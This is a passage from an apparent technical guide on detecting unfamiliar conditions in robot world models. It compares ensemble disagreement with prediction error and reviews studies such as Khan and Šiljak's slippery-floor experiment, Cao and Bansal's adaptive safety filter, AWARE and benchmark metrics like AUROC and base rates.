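The effect is larger when alarms are meant to be rare. With α = 0.0001 and λ still 0.01, one alarm lowers the working rate to about −0.0099, and each quiet mission raises it by only 0.000001. If all 500 robots shared this threshold, one alarm would prevent any robot from raising another for about 9,900 missions, or 95 minutes.

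Huriot and colleagues avoid this problem in ACoFi because a larger quantile makes their safety filter more cautious. After repeated errors the quantile becomes infinite, and the backup policy takes control. In an alarm, the same formula would produce fewer alerts, so a team cannot reuse it there without changing it.

A fixed upper limit on the threshold would keep the alarm from going completely silent. Cao and Bansal use such a limit in a safety filter that adapts to prediction errors, and calibrate it on whole trajectories, as UNISafe does. They use it to keep unrealistic states out of the filter's calculations, but in an alarm it would ensure that scores above the limit always exceed the threshold. The limit also brings back the assumption that new trajectories resemble the calibration ones, and their combined guarantee depends on that assumption.

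A warehouse could also update the threshold only after missions that staff have confirmed as normal. The long-run bound would no longer hold, but a persistent leak could no longer raise the threshold until the leak stopped triggering the alarm. With either version, the site should record the threshold over time, since a steady rise may be the only remaining sign of a shift that no longer triggers the alarm.

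## When the models agree and are wrong

Five dynamics models in an earlier example predicted that a transporter with a familiar load would travel 0.98, 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.02 metres in one second. Suppose the floor becomes slippery and no sensor detects it. The models receive the same load, speed and command, so they make the same five predictions. The wheels spin, and the robot travels only 0.70 metres. The average prediction is wrong by 0.30 metres, but the disagreement is still 0.014.

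The models also agree on the next prediction. The robot is now slower than planned, but the training records contain plenty of slow robots, so its new state is familiar. Only the step between the two states was unusual, and a disagreement score doesn't compare predictions with what happened. An alarm calibrated to sound on 5% of normal missions would therefore sound on about 5% of missions across the slippery floor.

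A robot with a camera might do better, because an object that keeps sliding looks different from one image to the next. But in the most direct test so far, the alarm sounded less often on a slippery floor than on a normal one.

### A slippery floor in a block-pushing task

Khan and Šiljak ran this test on DINO-WM, a world model that adds a small learned predictor to a pretrained image encoder with fixed weights. Such models can learn from recorded video without rewards or demonstrations. But the predictor outputs a single next latent state with no variance, so an ensemble is one of the few ways to estimate uncertainty before the robot acts.

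The task was Push-T, in which a simulated circular pusher moves a T-shaped block across a flat surface. Three predictors received the last three images, the pusher's position and velocity, and its actions, but no measurements of the block, so they could learn about its motion only from the images. Because the numbers in a latent state have no physical unit, Khan and Šiljak trained a probe, a small network that converts a latent state into the block's position. They could then measure each prediction's error in pixels. The block is 120 pixels across in a 512-pixel frame.

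The experiment used 200 pairs of rollouts. The rollouts in each pair had the same starting state and actions, but one contained a change partway through. The predictors made one-step predictions from real images, so their inputs could include visible evidence of the change. The table shows each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged rollout.

| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
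|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, on which the block slides on after a push | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block raised from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Unannounced 80-pixel shove, at the step when it happens | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting, same physics | No real change | 1.13 |

With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the alarm flagged about four of the 200 slippery rollouts (2%), compared with ten on the normal floor. Chance could explain part of that gap, but the alarm missed almost every slippery rollout. The shove could not affect the disagreement at first because it was not yet in the images. Two steps later, the displaced block was in full view, but the disagreement had fallen to 0.74 of its usual level and the alarm flagged only 3% of rollouts.

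The lighting change raised the disagreement more than any other change, although the simulated motion was identical. In a warehouse, an alarm that behaved like this would be more likely to sound for a failed lamp than for a coolant leak. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the alarm would flag normal rollouts before slippery ones. Reversing the alarm to look for unusually low disagreement would not work either, because the score also tends to be low when little is happening. Its rank correlation with how far the block moved was 0.57.

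That correlation makes the result on the slippery floor more surprising, because the block moved almost twice as far there, which should have raised the disagreement. When Khan and Šiljak sorted the steps into five groups by distance moved, the disagreement was 14% to 45% lower on the slippery floor in every group. They applied the same check to a series of tests with increasing contact friction, where disagreement had also seemed to fall. Most of that fall disappeared, because the block had moved less, so they do not count it as evidence.

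### Removing motion from the input

The encoder might have discarded the evidence of a slippery floor, or the predictors might not have used it. To find out, Khan and Šiljak trained a small classifier on the same image features. It distinguished slippery rollouts from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.77, so the features contained some evidence. For the change in contact friction, the AUROC was only 0.60, which suggests that the encoder was part of the problem there. The classifier may have detected differences in where the block ended up rather than how it slid.

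In the next experiment, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two older images the predictors received with copies of the current one, and did the same with the pusher's position and velocity. This removed all visible motion but kept the current scene and the real actions. On the slippery floor, the block had moved a median of 46 pixels over the three original images, so the predictors lost the information they needed to predict its slide.

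The predictions hardly changed when the older images no longer showed the block's motion. The error of the three predictors rose by 2% to 3%, and that of the published DINO-WM model fell by 2.5%. Replacing the older images with ones from an unrelated rollout raised the error by 6% to 65%. The predictors therefore used what the older images showed but barely used the block's motion between them. Disagreement followed the same pattern, rising by 5% without the motion and by 24% to 28% with the unrelated images.

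The cause is in the training data. On the normal floor the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current image and the action nearly determine the next image. The data also contained only one set of friction values. A predictor could therefore fit the data well without learning to use the block's motion.

A team can run the same check on its own model by replacing the history with copies of the latest input. The check needs some test data in which the history matters, such as a few staged slides, because on ordinary data even a model that can use motion might predict just as well without it.

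### Why more varied members may not help

Khan and Šiljak do not expect a more diverse ensemble to solve the problem. Different starting weights or encoders make models extrapolate differently from the information they use. But a slippery floor can be detected only from how the block responds to a push. If none of the models uses that response, none can distinguish a slippery floor from a normal one, and adding more models that ignore it will not increase disagreement when the floor is slippery.

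This prediction is untested, and it seems less likely to hold for the randomised priors described earlier. Each member's fixed random network would receive the older images whether or not the member had learned to use them. Training cancels the random network's output only for situations in the records, which don't include a block sliding with nothing touching it, so the members might disagree about that case.

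The study has other limits. It covers one task and one type of world model in a simulator without random variation or sensor noise. The three members were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model, and their error on held-out data was more than twice as large. Better training could change the alarm rates but is less likely to reverse the ratios, and the published model made just as little use of motion. The probe was also imprecise, with a median error of 4.8 pixels when the predictions were off by 7.9. After correcting for this, error on the slippery floor increased by a factor of 3.04 rather than 2.79.

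Cao and Bansal's tests offer some support from a different set-up, in which UNISafe missed a simulated slippery zone. Nobody has yet repeated the motion experiment on a warehouse robot.

### Long imagined rollouts

A planner that predicts many steps ahead receives no new images during the prediction, so a change in the floor after the first image cannot affect the models' disagreement. Even when the floor stays the same, disagreement can become misleading because the models base later predictions on their own earlier ones.

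Suppose a transporter's load leans by 10 degrees, much more than any load in the training records. Nearly all the recorded loads stood upright, so the world model predicts at each step that the lean will shrink to 70% of its previous value. After five imagined steps, the predicted lean is 1.7 degrees. The ensemble's members now agree because their input is an almost upright load, like those in the training records. If the real load still leans by 10 degrees, the error has grown to 8.3 degrees while the disagreement has fallen.

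Berger and colleagues found this drift in the simulated movement tasks described earlier. Their world models were recurrent, like Dreamer's, carrying a running summary of the past from step to step. The researchers showed the drift on maps of the latent state's usual movements, and they describe these observations as qualitative.

Their measurements of falling disagreement and growing error are firmer evidence, but the unfamiliar starts were the states with the highest disagreement, so some fall was likely anyway. They also began rollouts from the states with the lowest disagreement, where one would expect it to rise, but it stayed low while the error in body position grew.

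Berger and colleagues also executed the actions from the imagined rollouts in the simulator and found that the world models had systematically predicted too much reward. This is worse for a planner than random error. If the models always predict that the load will straighten itself, a fast turn looks both high-reward and safe, and low disagreement seems to confirm it.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested how well disagreement ranks errors at different distances from the training data. The ensemble had five predictors on a shared frozen image encoder, much like Khan and Šiljak's, and predicted a simulated running robot. When the robot's actions came from a trained policy and so stayed close to the training data, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678. With random actions it was 0.027, with a 95% interval of −0.029 to 0.080, which includes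 zero. Another test varied the starting situation and the actions separately, and the ranking got worse as either moved away from the training data.

Vakalis measured error in image features. Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement ranks such errors much better than it ranks physical errors, so even 0.678 may be too high an estimate for a robot that needs to predict where an object will be.

### Does disagreement shrink as the rollout goes on?

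The studies conflict on whether disagreement rises. It fell or stayed low in Berger and colleagues' recurrent models, but rose almost steadily over 50 steps under familiar conditions in Khan and Šiljak's study. Vakalis's results lie in between. The predicted states moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, but the combined test did not confirm an attraction like the one Berger and colleagues describe.

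The type of world model or the method of measurement may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues' predictors forecast only one step ahead from each state of a single imagined rollout. Khan and Šiljak's ensemble took its own predictions back as input, which may have let small differences between members accumulate.

One of Khan and Šiljak's results is closer to the shrinking pattern. When they used unfamiliar sequences of actions, the physical error after ten steps was 2.6 times as large as with ordinary actions, but the disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. By step 50, the disagreement was lower than with ordinary actions.

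The conflict matters less for an alarm than it might seem. As described earlier, even where disagreement kept rising, it became less correlated with physical error, and the step count ranked errors across the whole rollout as well as disagreement did. High disagreement late in a rollout therefore mainly indicates that the rollout is long. A team that uses disagreement to judge plans should rely on the first few steps and restart the rollout from real observations as often as it can.

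### Where disagreement remains useful

Disagreement was a fairly good guide to difficulty for predictions one step ahead in familiar conditions. Across 9,400 predictions, Khan and Šiljak found a rank correlation of 0.56 between disagreement and physical error, and an AUROC of 0.80 for identifying the worst quarter of predictions. The correlation was still 0.41 after they controlled for how far the block moved. A robot could use such a score to slow down for an awkward push, but not to detect a new floor.

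Results also differ between types of world model. Vakalis found rank correlations of 0.776 for TD-MPC2 and 0.417 for LeWorldModel on tests that included departures from the training data. Adding a measure of distance from the training data had slightly improved the ranking for the original five predictors, but the same formula made it slightly worse for both of these types. A team would therefore have to test such a correction on its own models.

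Ensembles that work on a few dozen measured positions and speeds do not seem to drift back to familiar states in the same way. Berger and colleagues compared their recurrent models with such an ensemble on a similar simulated runner. From an unfamiliar start, the ensemble's predictions became unstable, and its disagreement stayed high while its error was high, which is necessary for disagreement to work as an alarm. The comparison used only a few example rollouts.

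*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) provides indirect support from two simulated legged robots. Its model has five prediction heads on a shared recurrent network and works on 45 measured quantities for one robot and 105 for the other. During training, the software ended an imagined rollout once the average disagreement passed a threshold. For the first robot, disagreement was informative enough to decide when to stop: compared with always imagining 32 steps, this method used 72% fewer rollout steps and reduced the error of 160-step predictions from 0.429 to 0.389 on a normalised scale.

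The physics stayed the same in that experiment, so its results do not show whether the five heads would disagree on a slippery floor. The transporter in the opening example also uses only a few measured quantities, and its models agree on the wrong answer at the first step.

### Training across varied physics

Adding slippery floors, heavy loads and worn parts to the training data can make the alarm even less useful if nothing else changes. Suppose the transporter travels 1.00 metre on a dry floor and 0.70 metres on a slippery one, half its training trips are on each, and the models' inputs are the same on both. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.85 metres. With enough data, all five models will predict about that distance, so they will agree but be wrong by 0.15 metres on either floor. If they also predict a variance, each will learn a standard deviation of 0.15 metres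 and so treat the difference between the floors as random noise.

Pinon, Orsini and colleagues (2026), in *LeMémoire*, express this as a formula. If h is the recent history that a model receives and ξ stands for the hidden physics, the best prediction of the next latent state z′ is

P*(h) = average over ξ, given h, of E[z′ | h, ξ]

where E[z′ | h, ξ] is the expected next state under one particular set of physics. The better the history distinguishes between sets of physics, the less the model has to average over them.

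Researchers trained a world model on many versions of Push-T with different friction, damping and motor response. Without a way to infer the physics, a planner using this model succeeded in 50% of tasks with values outside the training range, compared with 54% for the original model, which was trained on a single set of physics. Inside the training range, the success rates were 56% with the new model and 65% with the original, so varied training alone made planning worse.

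A model may also fail to represent the property that matters, even after varied training. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated finger push objects that looked identical but differed in mass, drag and stiffness. They then measured how much of the variation in each property a linear formula could recover from the model's latent state. The formula recovered none of the variation in stiffness when the model received touch readings only as inputs, but 43% to 50% when the model had to predict them. Likewise, a picking arm's model may need to predict vacuum pressure, as well as receive it, before it represents a worn suction cup.

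The training records must also contain situations in which the physics makes a difference. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, propose measuring this with

headroom = I(ξ; s′ | s, a)

which is the information that the hidden physics ξ adds about the next state s′ once the model has the current state s and action a. It can be small because the physics hardly affects the outcome, or because the current state already reveals the physics. Wet and dry floors produce nearly the same motion under gentle braking, so thousands of such trips would add little headroom. The team would have to include hard stops.

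Khan and Šiljak think that training across different frictions would probably have solved their slippery-floor problem. They add that nothing in training pushes a model to represent what stays constant, and the next unfamiliar condition may be a change in one of those constants.

### Inferring friction and load from recent motion

A more promising remedy is for the model to estimate the hidden physics from recent motion and use the estimate as an extra input. Murillo-González and Liu's terrain labels, described earlier, do this for a ground robot. LeMémoire does it for an image-based world model. It stores each executed action, the states before and after it, and a standard model's error in predicting the result. A small network compresses these records into 16 numbers that describe the current physics, and the predictor receives those numbers along with its usual inputs. The model's weights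 stay fixed while the robot works.

With this memory, success on Push-T outside the training range rose from 50% to 72%, but only to 59% when the memory was limited to the current episode. One earlier episode reduced the error in predicting where a push would end from 31 to 12 pixels, and 150 episodes reduced it only to 10. When several properties had changed at once, a memory recorded under different physics lowered success to 20%, compared with 32% for the model trained without memory.

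The evidence from real robots is limited. Pinon and colleagues tested the method on recordings of a real arm, where a memory from the same scene reduced the prediction error by 1.3% on average. In simulation, a linear formula could recover damping but not friction from the 16 numbers. The model may still have used friction, because the forecasts of Tan and colleagues' models depended correctly on drag even though a linear formula recovered little of it from their latent states.

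*PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a longer history would be enough. The study trained DINO-WM on 135 physics settings and tried it on 75 planning tasks in each of several simulated environments. In one, an arm had to strike a puck so that it stopped at a target, with varying mass, friction and air drag. The plain model succeeded in 26.7% of tasks, a version with a longer history in 24.0%, and a version that first estimated the physics from a short clip of exploratory actions in 56.0%. On Push-T with a varying centre of mass, the figures were 53.3%, 54.7% and 62.7%. With only 75 tasks, that smaller gain could be due to chance.

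The exploratory actions reveal something about the physics only if they involve contact or movement. In *IMPULSE*, Jin and Chou (2026) used three short test pushes before each prediction of how a simulated block would move. The pushes reduced the error in predictions one second ahead by about 12%, and by a similar amount for blocks with properties outside the training range. Their predictor also used frozen image features, so frozen features don't by themselves prevent a model from using inferred physics. An arm could lift a parcel slightly before moving it, but a transporter can't safely test its brakes before every pallet.

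The estimate also takes time to adapt. When Pinon and colleagues changed the physics every 25 episodes, a memory of the last 50 transitions took about ten episodes to adjust. That may be fast enough for a worn tyre, but not for a puddle. *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* (2026) studies a simulated arm whose payload grows from 0.1 to 4 kilograms while it works. The software updates its estimate with each new observation but holds it constant within each prediction.

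The inference can still fail when training never included a physical rule. In *Scaling to Adapt* (2026), a world model trained on individual rules of movement learned from examples to handle new pairs of those rules. Its accuracy rose from 31.6% with no examples to 69.3% with 256. But when a new kind of gate should have blocked movement, the model often predicted motion straight through it, and examples reduced its accuracy on those cases.

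These experiments measured prediction and planning. They did not test whether disagreement becomes a better alarm, which Khan and Šiljak name as the test they would run next. In principle, an estimate of friction turns a dynamics shift into an input shift, which an ensemble can respond to. Suppose the five transporter models also receive estimated friction and were trained on values from 0.5 to 0.8. After some wheelspin, the estimate drops to 0.3. The models might then predict 0.60, 0.75, 0.82, 0.68 and 0.71 metres, which would raise the disagreement from 0.014 to 0.073.

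The alarm would still come only after the wheels had slipped. It would not sound at all if the software misclassified the slippery floor as a familiar condition, or if the models had learned to predict slippery floors correctly. In the second case the models' shared prediction would be accurate, but the robot would still need more room to stop. A team that has a reliable friction estimate should therefore set a limit on the estimate itself, as it would on a load cell reading.

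## Checking predictions against what happened

On the slippery floor, the transporter travelled 0.70 metres instead of the predicted 1.00. The models' disagreement did not reveal this prediction error of 0.30 metres. A robot that stores each prediction and compares it with the next measurement can detect a change even when its models agree on the wrong answer. This comparison needs only one model, and detectors such as PEDM use the prediction error as their main score.

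The software can calculate disagreement before the robot acts, but only from the models' outputs. Prediction error has to wait until after the step because it compares the prediction with a measurement of what happened. The problem being detected must not distort that measurement. If the wheels slip and the robot calculates distance from their rotation, it will record the expected one metre and the error will be zero. Matching a laser scan to a map would give the true distance of 0.70 metres.

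To judge whether an error is unusual, the software compares it with the errors it expects. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual formula:

d² = eᵀ S⁻¹ e

Here e is the list of errors and S is their expected covariance, which describes how much each error normally varies and how the errors vary together. For a single quantity, d² is the squared error divided by the expected variance. With an expected standard deviation of 0.03 metres, the transporter's error gives a d² of 100. If errors followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, only 5% would give a d² above 3.84. Real errors rarely fit a normal distribution closely, so it is safer to set the threshold using data from normal missions, as for disagreement.

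Short prediction steps give an earlier but weaker signal. After a tenth of a second, the transporter is only 3 centimetres behind its predicted position, which is hard to distinguish from noise if the laser locates it to within about 2 centimetres. After half a second it is 15 centimetres behind, and the error is clear.

In the block-pushing test described earlier, Khan and Šiljak also measured the distance between the predicted and observed image features, which a real robot could do too. This prediction error rose to 2.08 times its normal value on the slippery floor, where disagreement fell. It rose to 1.30 times when the friction between pusher and block increased, and to 5.08 times at the moment of the unannounced shove. With both thresholds set for 5% false alarms, prediction error flagged 85% of the rollouts with a shove and disagreement flagged 6%. Neither signal responded when the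 pusher's arm became sluggish, but that change didn't noticeably worsen the predictions.

A value model's predictions can be checked in the same way, although a single result is weak evidence if the outcome is only success or failure. In the earlier shoebox example, the model predicted a 0.91 chance of success, but a torn suction cup had lowered the true chance to 0.30. An alarm that triggers after three drops in a row would go off after about six picks on average. With an undamaged cup and independent picks, it would give a false alarm about once in 1,500 picks.

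### A safety filter that responds to its errors

Cao and Bansal built a safety filter based on prediction error. After each step, the software encodes the new image and measures the distance between the resulting latent state and the predicted one. It sets a radius from recent errors, using the adaptive threshold rule and upper limit described earlier. It then predicts the latent state that the next action would produce and searches within that radius of the prediction for the state with the lowest safety value. If that value is too low, a backup policy takes control.

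Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.50 and the limit is 0.15. After small prediction errors, the lowest value within the radius might be 0.40, so the robot continues. After large errors, the radius is wider and the lowest value might be 0.10, so the backup policy takes over. At the start, the filter uses the largest radius allowed because it has measured few prediction errors.

The first test used a simulated car and a world model trained on 1,500 trajectories. Cao and Bansal then added a "slippery" zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. In the run they show, the car enters the zone at the tenth step, and UNISafe's disagreement score stays below its threshold until the car hits an obstacle. A map of the score over the car's positions and headings shows no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone.

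ACoFi uses the gap between the critic's estimate and its target, which stays at zero for several steps after the car enters the zone. The critic learned from the same world model, so its estimates remain consistent with each other while the car approaches the obstacle too fast. Prediction error rises sharply as soon as the car enters, and the new filter steers it away. This example clearly demonstrates the mechanism, but it doesn't measure how often the filter would succeed.

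In a second, larger test, a simulated Franka arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 1,714 safe and 1,286 failed trajectories. Under familiar conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the other filters. Cao and Bansal then created mismatches by doubling or halving the length of the world model's time step, or by giving it images two or four steps old. Under these mismatches, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the non-adaptive LatentSafe.

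UNISafe had even fewer failures under the mismatches, but it often left the task unfinished. Its disagreement score repeatedly crossed the threshold, so the backup policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suggest that the task's many kinds of contact and larger range of actions made disagreement more common than in the car task. Their own filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, partly because the original control program had not learned to resume after an interruption.

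The hardware test used a Franka arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The robot replayed recorded actions, and the filter being tested could intervene. Each of the four filters had 20 replays of successful throws and 20 of failed ones in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. In familiar conditions, all four filters prevented many of the failures.

In the second condition, a sudden jerk threw the tomato out of the dustpan. LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few of these failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. UNISafe did well because the ensemble receives the action as an input, and the forceful action was unfamiliar. In the third condition, the images were ten steps old, or about 0.67 seconds. They still looked familiar, so disagreement stayed low in the run Cao and Bansal show. The best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new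 one.

These results support using prediction error as a signal, but they cover whole filters and don't measure how often an alarm would be false or how long it would take to detect a problem. Replays also can't show whether a filter would make the robot stall, as UNISafe did in simulation. Comparing timestamps would have detected the old images more directly. The search for the lowest safety value adds computing time. The new filter needed 39.59 milliseconds per step on an RTX 5090, more than twice as long as UNISafe but within the 67 milliseconds available.

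The prediction error may be slightly too small in this type of world model because the encoder calculates the observed latent state from both the new image and the prediction. This could pull the observed state towards the prediction. Cao and Bansal describe their filter as reactive and without a formal safety guarantee.

### Does a more elaborate score work better?

*Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) compared a plain prediction error with more elaborate scores on recorded Push-T demonstrations, cut into 3.2-second windows. Five models predicted the pusher's next position from its current position and the commanded one. The plain error was the largest difference in a window between the models' average prediction and the recorded position. The test contained 700 normal windows and 5,250 altered ones, for example with part of the path rotated or some commands in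 reverse order.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain prediction error | 0.982 |
| Prediction error divided by the ensemble's spread | 0.972 |
| Highest of the divided error and two measures of abrupt change | 0.957 |
| Ensemble's spread alone | 0.828 |

Dividing the error by the spread can lower the score when both are high. The altered windows tended to have a larger spread, so the division probably cancelled part of the error signal. Or recommends choosing one score to trigger the alarm and recording the others for diagnosis.

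The test strongly favours prediction error, as the study acknowledges. Each alteration changed either the positions or the commands and left the other as recorded, which creates exactly the mismatch that the plain score measures. The method is also meant to check a proposed sequence of states and actions before the robot executes it. The AUROC of 0.982 therefore doesn't show how well prediction error would detect a slippery floor.

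### AWARE: prediction error with an estimate of the dynamics

In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) tested prediction error on a real machine, a small robotic crane with a hanging load. They trained a world model in simulation while varying the motors' strength and inertia and the load's mass. A second network learned to estimate these hidden properties from the last 64 steps (3.2 seconds) of motion.

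AWARE calculates two scores. One measures how far the estimated properties have moved from those in a set of normal reference runs. The other is the prediction error over one second, divided by the standard deviation that the world model predicts. For the second score, the world model always receives the normal estimate of the crane's properties, because with the current estimate it would adapt to a weak motor and predict the weak motion correctly, which would hide the fault. In one version of AWARE, using the current estimate reduced this score's average precision from 0.90 to 0.81.

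Five people operated the crane for 240 runs, of which 80 were normal, 40 included a blow to the load or cable, and 120 had one motor at 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed. The team measured the motion once with accurate motion capture and once with ordinary cameras, which gave much noisier data. Average precision is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over alarm thresholds that detect increasing shares of the faults. A random score had an average precision of 0.17 in this test.

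| Method | Average precision, motion capture | Average precision, cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| AWARE, prediction error alone | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| AWARE, estimated properties alone | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| AWARE, both scores | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Best competing method | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Prediction error lost almost half its average precision with the noisy cameras. It was better at detecting blows and severe motor faults, while the estimated properties mostly helped detect milder motor faults of the kind covered in training. The estimate identified the faulty motor in 88% of cases with cameras only and in 93% with motion capture. It took about four seconds to settle after a fault began, which would be too slow to help with a puddle.

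Both scores compare the crane with its reference runs, so a harmless new operating point can cause false alarms. Beddow and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that drives onto different terrain. They suggest updating the reference runs regularly, or keeping separate references for the machine and its surroundings, but they tested neither. A warehouse transporter that moves from concrete to resin might need a separate reference for each floor.

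### Hazards that allow only one step

Prediction error can reveal a change only after the change has affected the robot's motion. In the earlier wet-floor example, the error stays small until the robot brakes hard, which is too late to avoid the pallet.

Gripping has the same problem. In five manipulation tasks, *TacPAC* (2026) found that frames in which contact began or ended made up 4.9% of the touch-sensor images but accounted for 18.6% of the change in them. The robot received this evidence only after starting a planned sequence of actions.

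One alternative is to predict the outcome just before contact. *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) used a world model to simulate the result of closing a gripper, and a classifier trained on labelled successes and failures then decided whether to stop. In 50 live runs per task, the classifier flagged 88% of failed cup grasps and 8% of successful ones, compared with 100% and 25% for boxes. This check can stop a grasp before it fails, but it still depends on the world model, so it would miss a torn suction cup that leaves the model's inputs unchanged.

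### Changed floor, faulty sensor or different lighting?

The same prediction error can have different causes. *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025) describes wheel-speed sensors that get stuck, lose their signal or become noisy. If a sensor sticks at 0.70 metres per second while the transporter travels at 1.00, the error after one second is 0.30 metres, the same as on the slippery floor.

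Comparing independent sensors can help separate these cases. The table shows the distance each sensor measured in a hypothetical example where the models predicted 1.00 metre.

| Wheels | Inertial sensor | Laser | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 0.70 m | 0.70 m | Wheel slip |
| 0.70 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | Faulty wheel sensor |
| 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 0.70 m | Faulty laser measurement |

A wheel sensor stuck at its usual value could also produce the first row, and a change of speed would reveal that fault. *Improved Planetary Rover Inertial Navigation and Wheel Odometry Performance* (2019) compares wheels with inertial sensors in this way. It calculates a slip ratio, 1 − v/(rω), where v is the vehicle's speed, r the wheel's radius and ω its rotation speed. The rover's software treats slip as significant only if the ratio's absolute value is above 0.3 and the mismatch also passes a statistical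 test. The transporter's ratio is exactly 0.30, so this rule would not count its slip as significant.

Software that assumes the wrong cause of a prediction error can make the problem worse. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2026) uses large prediction errors to reject data from faulty sensors in driving simulations. On a slippery floor, the same response could discard the correct laser measurement and leave the robot relying on measurements from its slipping wheels.

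Image-based world models also respond to harmless changes in appearance. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested DINO-WM, the type of model Khan and Šiljak used. Shifting the colours raised its error by 0.050, about sixteen times as much as giving it the wrong action did. With another model and other videos, a colour change lasting the whole clip lowered the error. A failed lamp could therefore cause a false alarm or hide a real fault.

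Hristov and colleagues also simulated a ball above a solid platform or a hole, and made it either stop or fall. The model's average error was higher when the ball stopped, even on the platform, where stopping was correct. A threshold chosen on similar scenes wrongly flagged about 69% of the physically possible clips.

This sensitivity can be useful for a robot that has to notice poor visibility. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, trained one world model on videos of successful gauge readings and another on videos of known failures. If both models had a large prediction error, for example because of glare, the software classified the video as unfamiliar. It classified about 91% of videos correctly in each of the three groups (successes, known failures and unfamiliar videos), but with a stricter threshold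 it recognised only 77% of the unfamiliar ones. A warehouse could try the same approach with one model trained on trips over dry floors and another on staged trips over wet ones. If only the wet-floor model had a small error, that would suggest the floor was wet.

### Errors during normal contact

Even normal contact is hard to predict. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) points out that forces spike and speeds jump on contact. *TaSA* (2026) trained a robot hand to predict the touch signals from its own fingers. The prediction error stayed near zero during steady contact and rose mainly when contact began or ended. In the tomato experiment, Cao and Bansal likewise saw a spike when the tomato bounced as the arm gripped the dustpan.

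A single threshold high enough to ignore these spikes could miss a slow slide between them. Setting a separate threshold for each stage of the task, as described earlier for disagreement, would help. Another option is to predict a more informative quantity. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that predicts the forces on a robot's gripper, so contact problems that don't show in the images still produce a prediction error.

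### Reading the two signals together

To combine the signals, the software has to store each prediction's disagreement and match it with the error for the same step. Each signal needs its own threshold. The combinations below suggest where to look first, but they don't prove a cause.

| Disagreement | Prediction error | What it suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Conditions look familiar and the predictions are accurate so far, but a hazard may not have affected either signal yet | Gentle driving on a wet floor |
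| High | Low | The input is unfamiliar, but the average prediction was right this time | New packaging that the suction cups hold well |
| Low | High | The physics has changed in a way the models' inputs don't reveal, or a sensor is faulty | Wheels spinning on a slippery floor |
| High | High | The input is unfamiliar and the predictions are wrong | A measured load far above the training range that makes the robot travel less far than predicted |

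## Scoring a detector on benchmarks

Disagreement and prediction error help staff interpret a single alarm. To choose between detectors, a team must also measure how often and how soon each one responds to known changes. Researchers usually do this on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks with changes introduced at known times.

### What each measure leaves out

AUROC is the most common measure. It summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a warehouse alarm uses only one, which must cause few false alarms. Suppose detector A scores 80% of abnormal missions above every normal mission and can't distinguish the other 20% from normal ones. Detector B's scores follow a Gaussian distribution whose mean is 1.8 standard deviations higher for abnormal missions than for normal ones. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.90. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, A detects 80% of abnormal missions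 and B detects 30%. At 0.01%, A still detects 80%, but B detects only 3%.

The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate shows this difference, but not when the alarms came. Agia counts a failure as detected if the warning comes at any step of the failed run, even after the goods have fallen or before anything has gone wrong. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses a stricter rule based on when each failure began, and lists earlier alarms separately instead of counting them as detections.

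Detection delay measures how long a detector takes to raise an alarm after conditions change, but an average delay can hide missed changes. If a team leaves out the misses, a detector that finds only the most obvious changes looks fast. If the team counts each miss as a delay of one full run, an average of half a run could mean that the detector caught every change halfway through, or that it caught half of them immediately and missed the rest. For a hazard with a deadline, such as a wet floor, the share of changes detected in time is more useful.

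False alarms per operating hour show how much work a detector causes. If missions last three minutes, false alarms on 1% of them mean one every five hours of driving. At ten time steps a second, false alarms on 1% of steps mean 360 flagged steps an hour. The report should state when consecutive flagged steps count as one alarm. The hourly average still doesn't show whether the alarms are spread evenly across robots or come from a few.

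### Why most alarms can be false

The fleet of 500 robots in the earlier example completes 150,000 missions a day. Suppose 150 of those missions involve unfamiliar conditions. A detector that finds 90% of the 150 and raises false alarms on 1% of normal missions produces 135 correct alarms and about 1,500 false ones, so only 8% of its alarms are right. On a benchmark with equal numbers of normal and abnormal missions, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be right.

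The detector's AUROC, detection rate and false-alarm rate are the same in both cases. Only the base rate, the share of missions that are abnormal, has changed. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%. At 0.01%, about 90% of alarms would be correct, but only if the detector still found 90% of the novelties at that stricter threshold.

Average precision also depends on the base rate. A random score would have achieved 0.17 in the crane experiment described earlier, but it achieves about 0.5 on a benchmark with equal numbers of normal and abnormal cases. Results from the two tests can't be compared directly.

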